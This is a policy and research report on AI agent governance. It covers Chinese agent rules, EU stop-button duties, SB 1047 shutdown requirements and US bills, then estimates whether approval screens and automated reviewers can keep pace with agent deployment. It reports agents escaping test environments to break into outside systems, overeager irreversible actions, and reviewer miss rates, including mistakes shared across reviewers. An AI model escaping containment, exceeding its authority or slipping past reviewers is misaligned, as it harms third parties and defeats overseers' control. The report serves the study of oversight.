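### China's tiers of decision authority

On 8 May 2026 three Chinese government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration, issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* provides a full translation. The Opinions call for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions it may make alone. In every case, users should keep the right to know what the agent does and the final say over it, and the agent must not go beyond what the user has authorised.

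The Opinions do not assign particular actions to these tiers, and in the shop's case it is unclear who the user is. A customer who closes an account has a good claim to the final decision on deleting the record, while a refund spends the shop's money. The sensible reading is that the customer must authorise the deletion and the shop must authorise the refund.

Accounts differ on whether the Opinions are binding. Nair's *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework* describes them as a binding regulation that took effect on 15 July 2026. The translated text does not support that, since it contains no effective date or penalties. For sensitive sectors, it directs regulators to decide where agents may operate and to impose filing, testing and product recalls "in accordance with laws, regulations" and standards, so the legal force has to come from those other rules. The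 closing part assigns tasks to ministries. The government's English summary, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls the document "implementation guidelines".

Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, similarly regards the Opinions in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* as a supporting policy document aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned firms and large platforms, with legislation to follow. The Opinions therefore direct officials and show companies what to expect, but do not by themselves create a duty that a court could enforce against the shop. They place everyday uses such as entertainment and office work under self-assessment, reporting and platform rules. A shop that sells through a large platform might first encounter the requirements as conditions in that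 platform's contract.

The Opinions also call on the industry to do research on tools that detect, block and recover from agents' improper behaviour, but they do not require each agent to have a stop function.

### Chinese standards, draft and mandatory

Technical standards are starting to add more specific requirements. On 29 July 2026 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a draft on how agents interact with one another and with outside tools, with comments due by 12 August. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) reports that the draft recommends safeguards such as identity authentication and access control. The draft addresses companies that provide agents or tools, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026). Under such a standard, the shop's agent would have to prove its identity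 to the payment company, which would then check what the agent is allowed to do. These checks would help against a stolen token, but not against a mistaken refund that the agent had permission to issue.

*全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026) reports that the national standards authority has approved work on a separate, mandatory standard of basic security requirements for agents. China Mobile is one of three organisations leading the drafting. The standard will cover agents offered to the public, and officials intend it as a legal basis for supervision, testing and market access. Customers use the shop's agent directly, so the standard would probably apply to it. But the approval only starts the drafting, so the requirements and their start date have not been decided.

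The most direct Chinese advice on refunds is voluntary. *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (曹 and 向, 2026) describes a June guide for AI assistants from Xinhuanet, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and other organisations. The guide calls for human review of high-risk operations. In financial services, it requires human review of any operation on funds and a full record of each transaction. A bank following the guide could not let an agent pay refunds without human review. An ordinary shop could argue that it does not provide financial services, but deleting its customer records would probably still count as a high-risk operation that needs review.

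In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a self-discipline pact on agents, as 科技日报's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) reports.

### The EU's stop function

Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains the clearest legal requirement for a stop function. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-trust it, and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

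A "safe state" corresponds to a safe stopping point, as in the earlier address migration. For a refund agent, a safe state would at least leave no customer with a half-finished payment. The article sets no time limit and does not specify whether a stop must reach subagents, scheduled jobs and requests already queued with another company.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. The duties would apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

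Whether Article 14 applies to a general-purpose agent depends on its intended purpose, not on how many things it can do. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as selecting job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure. It does not list handling refunds or customer records, so the shop would normally have no duty under Article 14. If the shop adapted the agent to screen job applicants, the system could become high-risk, and the shop could take on a provider's duties under Article 25.

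The shop's most relevant binding duty in Europe comes from an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Where the risk warrants it, companies that handle personal data must be able to restore access to it in a timely manner after a technical incident. An agent wrongly deleting customer records would be such an incident. The regulation does not require anyone to approve the deletion, but it gives the shop a legal reason to keep a backup that the agent cannot reach.

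Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce these since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly in December, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December that Reuters relayed. Both companies had disclosed that agents left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the Act would not apply to a model until a company sells it, although the model could do the same damage to outsiders during testing.

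### SB 1047 and its full shutdown

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability with SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and to some expensive modified versions. Before training such a model, its developer would have had to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. Companies renting out enough computing power to train such a model would have needed a similar ability to shut down a customer's use of that computing power.

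The duty would not have covered weights that others had already copied. The bill did not define "promptly". It required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill would have imposed no requirements on the shop. But if the shop's agent had depended on a covered model, a full shutdown would have stopped it along with every other customer's agent, perhaps in the middle of a refund. The shop would have needed a record of unfinished payments and staff who could complete them.

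Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The refund agent illustrates his point, since a cheap model with permission to delete customer records can do more harm to a shop than an expensive one that can only read them. The objection is weaker for self-replication and break-ins, where a model's abilities matter more than the job it was given. California's later law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not require them to be able to shut a model down fully.

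### Federal proposals in the United States

Nair reports that the Congressional Research Service knew of no US government guidance specifically on agentic AI as of 6 July 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three major proposals on advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law.

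| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for unintended actions against third parties |

Blocking a model is different from stopping an agent that is already running. The MONITOR Act could keep a dangerous model off the market, but the shop could not learn from a model's approval whether its own agent had too much access to customer records. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the shop's problem. If the agent damaged another company's data, that company might have a claim against the model's developer. The shop might not count as a third party, because it is the developer's customer. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18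 months.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. Reason reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Its effect on agents that copy themselves would depend on how it defines those traits. A ban on copying weights to outside machines would not affect the shop, but a broader ban on replication could cover an agent that starts extra instances during a sale. The Beijing red line is also unclear about which of these kinds of replication it covers.

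### The case for binding rules and for guidance

The main argument for binding rules is that some of the harm falls on people other than the operator. If the shop's agent deletes the wrong records, customers lose their order histories and guarantees. In 法治日报's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026), Zhao Jingwu argues that agent security is therefore not a private matter for companies or users, and that damage becomes more systemic as agents spread. Zhao also points out that an agent can probe for weaknesses without rest, while defenders still depend on people. The commentary discusses China's new five-year plan for digital development, which calls for better assessment and filing of agents.

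Binding rules can also apply to companies that the operator cannot influence. A small shop cannot make its payment company offer a cancellation period for refunds or make its database host delay deletions. A law could require both, which would benefit all of those companies' customers.

Guidance is easier to correct than law. Singapore revised its framework four months after publishing it, while the EU had to amend its law to change a date. Zhao accepts that the technology, the business models and the division of work between companies are still unsettled, which makes it hard to assign responsibilities in law. A detailed rule can also require the wrong thing. If a law required human approval for every refund, the shop could comply by having a tired employee approve them all without checking.

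That objection applies much more to approval than to stopping and recovery. The right threshold for approving refunds differs from shop to shop and may change as agents improve, so guidance suits it better. A duty to be able to stop an agent and restore deleted records would not depend on that threshold. An inspector could test compliance by ordering a stop on a test system and checking whether a queued refund still went out.

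## Whether safeguards can keep pace with deployment

An inspector can check whether a safeguard works today by ordering a stop on one shop's test system, but that test doesn't show whether safeguards in general will hold when agents take ten times as many actions. The answer to that depends on what one measures, and four quantities are useful.

| Quantity | Safeguards keep pace if it |
|---|---|
| Share of agents, or of their tool calls, with a given safeguard | rises as agents spread |
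| Harmful actions that get through per day | does not grow with the number of tool calls |
| Human attention per action | falls no faster than other checks improve |
| Time needed to notice and stop a failure | stays shorter than the time an agent needs to do lasting damage |

Counting harm per day is a strict standard. Road safety is usually judged per mile driven, and a company whose agents do twice as much work might accept twice as many mistakes. But the people whose websites or data those agents damage get nothing from the extra work, so the total harm matters more to them.

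The evidence is thinnest on how long it takes to notice a failure, and consists mostly of single incidents, such as the false murder tip that Philadelphia's police heard about more than two months later. Adding agents doesn't necessarily slow detection, but it makes each hour of delay more harmful. An agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds makes 360 in an hour, and a hundred such agents make 36,000.

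### Thirty agents, 240 safety fields

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of which agents have which safeguards. It documents 30 prominent general-purpose agents as of 31 December 2025, 24 of which came out or received major agentic features in 2024 and 2025.

The team filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Eight of the fields concern safety, and the team found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56 percent). This share was highest for platforms that automate business work (66 percent) and lowest for chat products (44 percent).

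Only four agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The others had at most an evaluation of the underlying model, which leaves out the harness, the tools and the permissions. According to the summary on the AI Agent Index website, 13 agents are at the highest levels of autonomy, so nine of those had no such published evaluation.

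The Index also records how users can control each agent.

| Control | What the public documents described |
|---|---|
| Approval | 3 command-line agents ask before sensitive steps such as file edits and commands; 4 browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments |
| Watching critical actions live | 5 of 30 agents |
| Pausing or stopping | 20 of 30 agents; 4 others run autonomously with no documented way to stop them |
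| Sandbox or virtual machine | 9 of 30 agents |
| Monitoring of usage | 12 of 30 agents offer none, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit |

Some business platforms offer only a switch that stops every agent or withdraws the whole deployment. An operator with one misbehaving agent among fifty would have to halt all of them, and might hesitate. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users little chance to intervene while a task was running. HubSpot's Breeze asks for approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically when data changes can run without approval.

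A blank field means only that the team found no public information. Companies may have safeguards they never described, and just four of the 30 gave substantive comments on their entries. A documented stop button may also fail, as Khan's tests of agent frameworks showed. The survey predates auto mode and Auto-review, so coverage among the largest products has probably improved since. Customers of smaller companies still have little information about safeguards when they choose an agent.

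### What agents do in practice

An index of products gives a rarely used agent the same weight as one with millions of users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts tool calls instead. In February, the company used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls sampled at random from the service other companies use to build on its models.

About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the calls. Only 0.8 percent of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible.

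People had some part in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may also come from experienced users who give agents more freedom.

Data from Claude Code supports the second explanation. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. (A turn is the stretch between the agent starting work and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

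That is plausible, but interruptions are a weaker safeguard than the comparison suggests. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32 percent), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Few of the listed reasons involve preventing damage. An interruption also comes too late to stop an action that takes a second and can't be undone.

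The study has other limits. It covers one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to test for and reverse. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so 73 percent is an upper bound. Anthropic couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later.

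The February study's figures are also becoming outdated. A later Anthropic study found that the share of GitHub projects using coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users averaged 20 hours a week with the tool. Since August, auto mode has replaced manual approval as the default for most of these users. If Anthropic repeated the study now, it would probably find less human involvement and more automated review.

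### Fourteen in a million

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much harm gets through. The number of unwanted irreversible actions that pass a reviewer is

N × i × u × m

where N is the number of tool calls, i the share that are irreversible, u the share of those that nobody wanted, and m the reviewer's miss rate. For a million tool calls, i = 0.8 percent gives 8,000 irreversible actions. Suppose that 1 percent of these are unwanted, which is an assumption with no measurement behind it. That makes 80. If the reviewer misses 17 percent, the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode on a different set of actions, about 14 get through.

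| Tool calls | Irreversible | Unwanted (1% assumed) | Miss rate | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8,000 | 80 | 17% | 14 |
| 2 million | 16,000 | 160 | 17% | 27 |
| 2 million | 16,000 | 160 | 8.5% | 14 |
| 2 million, half as many irreversible | 8,000 | 80 | 17% | 14 |

Each time the volume of agent actions doubles, the miss rate has to halve to keep the number of missed dangerous actions at 14. After four doublings, the miss rate would have to be about 1.1 percent. Even proving such a rate would be difficult, because a developer would need about 280 dangerous test actions without a miss to be 95 percent confident of it. Anthropic's collection of real overeager actions had 52.

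The last row of the table shows an easier way. Halving any of the factors has the same effect, and delaying deletions lowers the share of irreversible actions without anyone having to recognise the dangerous ones. That share could also double, with no change in the number of tool calls, if agents move from software into customer service and finance, where more of the work consists of sending messages and making payments.

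The estimate so far assumes that a reviewer checks every tool call. Suppose instead that it checks 80 percent of them and the rest go unchecked, with unwanted actions spread evenly. The reviewer then sees 64 of the 80 unwanted actions and misses 11, while the other 16 all go through. That makes 27 in total, the same as if the volume had doubled, and more than half come from the unchecked calls. Under these assumptions, extending an ordinary reviewer to agents that have none would prevent more harm than perfecting the reviewer where it already runs.

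These totals are not forecasts, because they depend on the assumed share of irreversible actions that are unwanted. If that share were 0.1 percent, one or two unwanted actions would get through, and if it were 10 percent, 136 would. The calculation also counts a mistaken email the same as a lost database.

### Why safeguards might fall behind

The pessimistic argument has three premises. The amount of work agents do is growing faster than people's capacity to check it, so people check a shrinking share. The automated reviewers meant to check the rest are also models and have the same faults as the agents. Competition favors products that interrupt their users less, so no developer can slow down without losing users to competitors. If all three hold, the number of harmful actions that safeguards fail to stop will keep rising.

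### Longer tasks, the same number of hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the time a human expert would need for tasks that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours in November on new, harder tasks. They also found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year.

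If a person spends ten minutes checking each finished task, a one-hour task gets ten minutes of checking per hour of expert work, while a 27-hour task gets about 22 seconds per hour.

METR's exact time horizons are uncertain. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, and the premise depends on that growth rate.

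A more serious objection is that the tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure was growing much more slowly. The horizon also doesn't measure how long agents run unsupervised. When METR credited Claude Opus 4.5 with tasks of nearly five hours, only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes.

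Even so, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Human attention cannot double in seven months without adding people. New users bring their own attention, so growth in the number of users is less of a problem than growth in how much each user delegates. Someone who already spends 20 hours a week with an agent can perhaps double that time, but could start ten agents at once tomorrow. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist. This is an upper bound that assumes the agents run on cheap models.

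Human attention per action does shrink as deployment grows, but this matters less if most actions don't need it. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 33 seconds with the most effective approval screen. At that pace, reviewing a million tool calls would take about 9,200 hours, more than four years of full-time work, while reviewing only the 8,000 irreversible ones would take about 73 hours.

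Reviewing only the irreversible actions saves time, but software has to identify them correctly, and people disagree about many of the labels. Given the evidence on approval fatigue, 74 hours of approvals is also still far more than anyone can do attentively, so something has to narrow down the 8,000 irreversible actions before people review them.

### Cheap reviewers and shared mistakes

Reviewing agents' actions falls to automated reviewers, and money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The price falls fastest when a score has just been reached for the first time, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

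Suppose checking a tool call costs one cent, so a million checks cost $10,000. If the price falls 13-fold in a year while the number of calls grows tenfold, the bill drops to about $7,700. At the slower rate, a fall of nearly fivefold, the bill roughly doubles to $21,000. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) based these rates on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Reviewing an agent's actions is a different kind of work, so the rates may not apply to it. A reader who commented on the shorter article expected the cost of completed, checked work to fall much more slowly, because it includes retries, verification and a person's sign-off.

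A developer could spend the savings on more reviewers and block an action if any of them objects. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 17 percent of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, two reviewers miss 0.17² = 2.9 percent. But if a share s of dangerous actions fools every reviewer, and each reviewer independently misses a share q of the rest, then k reviewers miss

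s + (1 − s) × qᵏ

The right-hand column uses s = 10 percent, an assumed figure.

| Reviewers | Miss rate, independent mistakes | Miss rate, 10% fool every reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 10.0% |

A second reviewer would offset two and a half doublings of volume if the reviewers' mistakes were independent, but less than one doubling if they shared mistakes. With shared mistakes, further reviewers would add almost nothing except false alarms.

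Reality looks closer to the right-hand column. The 1,053 people in Anthropic's test refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands overall. If their mistakes had been independent of the automated reviewer's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they refused only six. Some commands evidently look harmless to both people and models. Products also share models. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A fault in one family can therefore appear in many products at once, although a repair can spread just as widely.

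Reviewers can improve in other ways. After Apollo Research's attacks, Anthropic cut auto mode's miss rate on them from 12 to 7 percent, which would offset most of one doubling. Stating the user's limits explicitly produced the largest gain in any of the tests, cutting the miss rate of Claude Code's reviewer from 67 to 8 percent, which would offset three doublings. The premise that reviewers share the agents' faults is therefore largely correct, but many of those faults come from missing information. Developers can supply more of it, though they can't repeat the same gain every year.

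### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Developers increasingly run agents in teams, and tests of a single agent may not predict how a team behaves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared how one agent and a team of nine, all running the same model, handled the same job. In the team, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent.

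In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and a $1,000 average covers treatment for only 14. The agents therefore had to choose how far to favour safety over savings.

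Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two other models. On a second job, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap (3 points) and the others ranged from 12 to 17. A model's good result on one job is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

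The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could act. They used a model to check the transcripts for whether any agent tested the finished program, discovered that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but only 4 points higher after accounting for these three behaviours. In the recommender task, the link was weaker and held consistently for only one of the five models.

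Two measures helped most, especially together. In one, the manager made a coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a document listing the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, the lead raised the team's score by 26 points, the document by 15 and the two together by 32. The document didn't lead to more testing, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious. On the recommender task, using both brought the teams' scores close to the single agent's for every model except Opus 4.6, whose team stayed 8 points behind.

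Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system, and neither did telling every coder that safety was their personal responsibility. Adding reviewers may therefore not be a dependable way to scale up safety. The remedy, appointing a safety lead, requires few extra resources because it mainly gives one existing agent a different role. But it conflicts with least privilege, since the safety lead can edit, and therefore damage, every file. Its own actions need a check.

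Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. Their scores also measure how agents balanced two goals in their instructions. Unlike a stray deletion, a cheap program that misses patients is not an unauthorised action. The study therefore provides better evidence that responsibility gets lost in teams than it does about how often teams would delete the wrong database.

### Fewer interruptions and delayed models

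Indirect evidence suggests that competition rewards agents that ask less. Users switch off prompts that annoy them, and Staufer and colleagues describe Comet as continuing by itself where ChatGPT Agent stops to ask before a checkout. But Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with human testers showed that fewer interruptions don't have to mean less protection.

In its February study, Anthropic argued that rules requiring approval for every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company has an interest in this conclusion because it profits from agents that run freely, but the trials of human approval mostly support the claim.

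The reviewer in auto mode shows the conflict between convenience and safety more clearly, because its second stage accepts more misses in return for fewer false alarms. A rival with a stricter reviewer would stop more harm but annoy more customers. Buyers can push for more safety when they know what to ask for. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 25 had some documented security or compliance standard, because business customers expect one. But these standards mostly cover how a company handles data, and don't test whether its agent takes unintended actions such as deleting the wrong file.

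Regulation could ease competitive pressure by binding every company at once, but the EU's oversight duties for high-risk AI systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. If METR's trend continued until then, agents' time horizons would be more than ten times longer.

Some developers have slowed down voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. This is good evidence that competition does not make all delay impossible.

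It is weaker evidence that delays will be long enough. Six weeks is less than half the doubling time on METR's trend, and Anthropic's competitors made no matching commitment in that announcement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The filters are also aimed at people who misuse a model, not at agents that exceed their instructions. And a pause on new models does not limit the ones already in use, so customers can double their tool calls during the pause.
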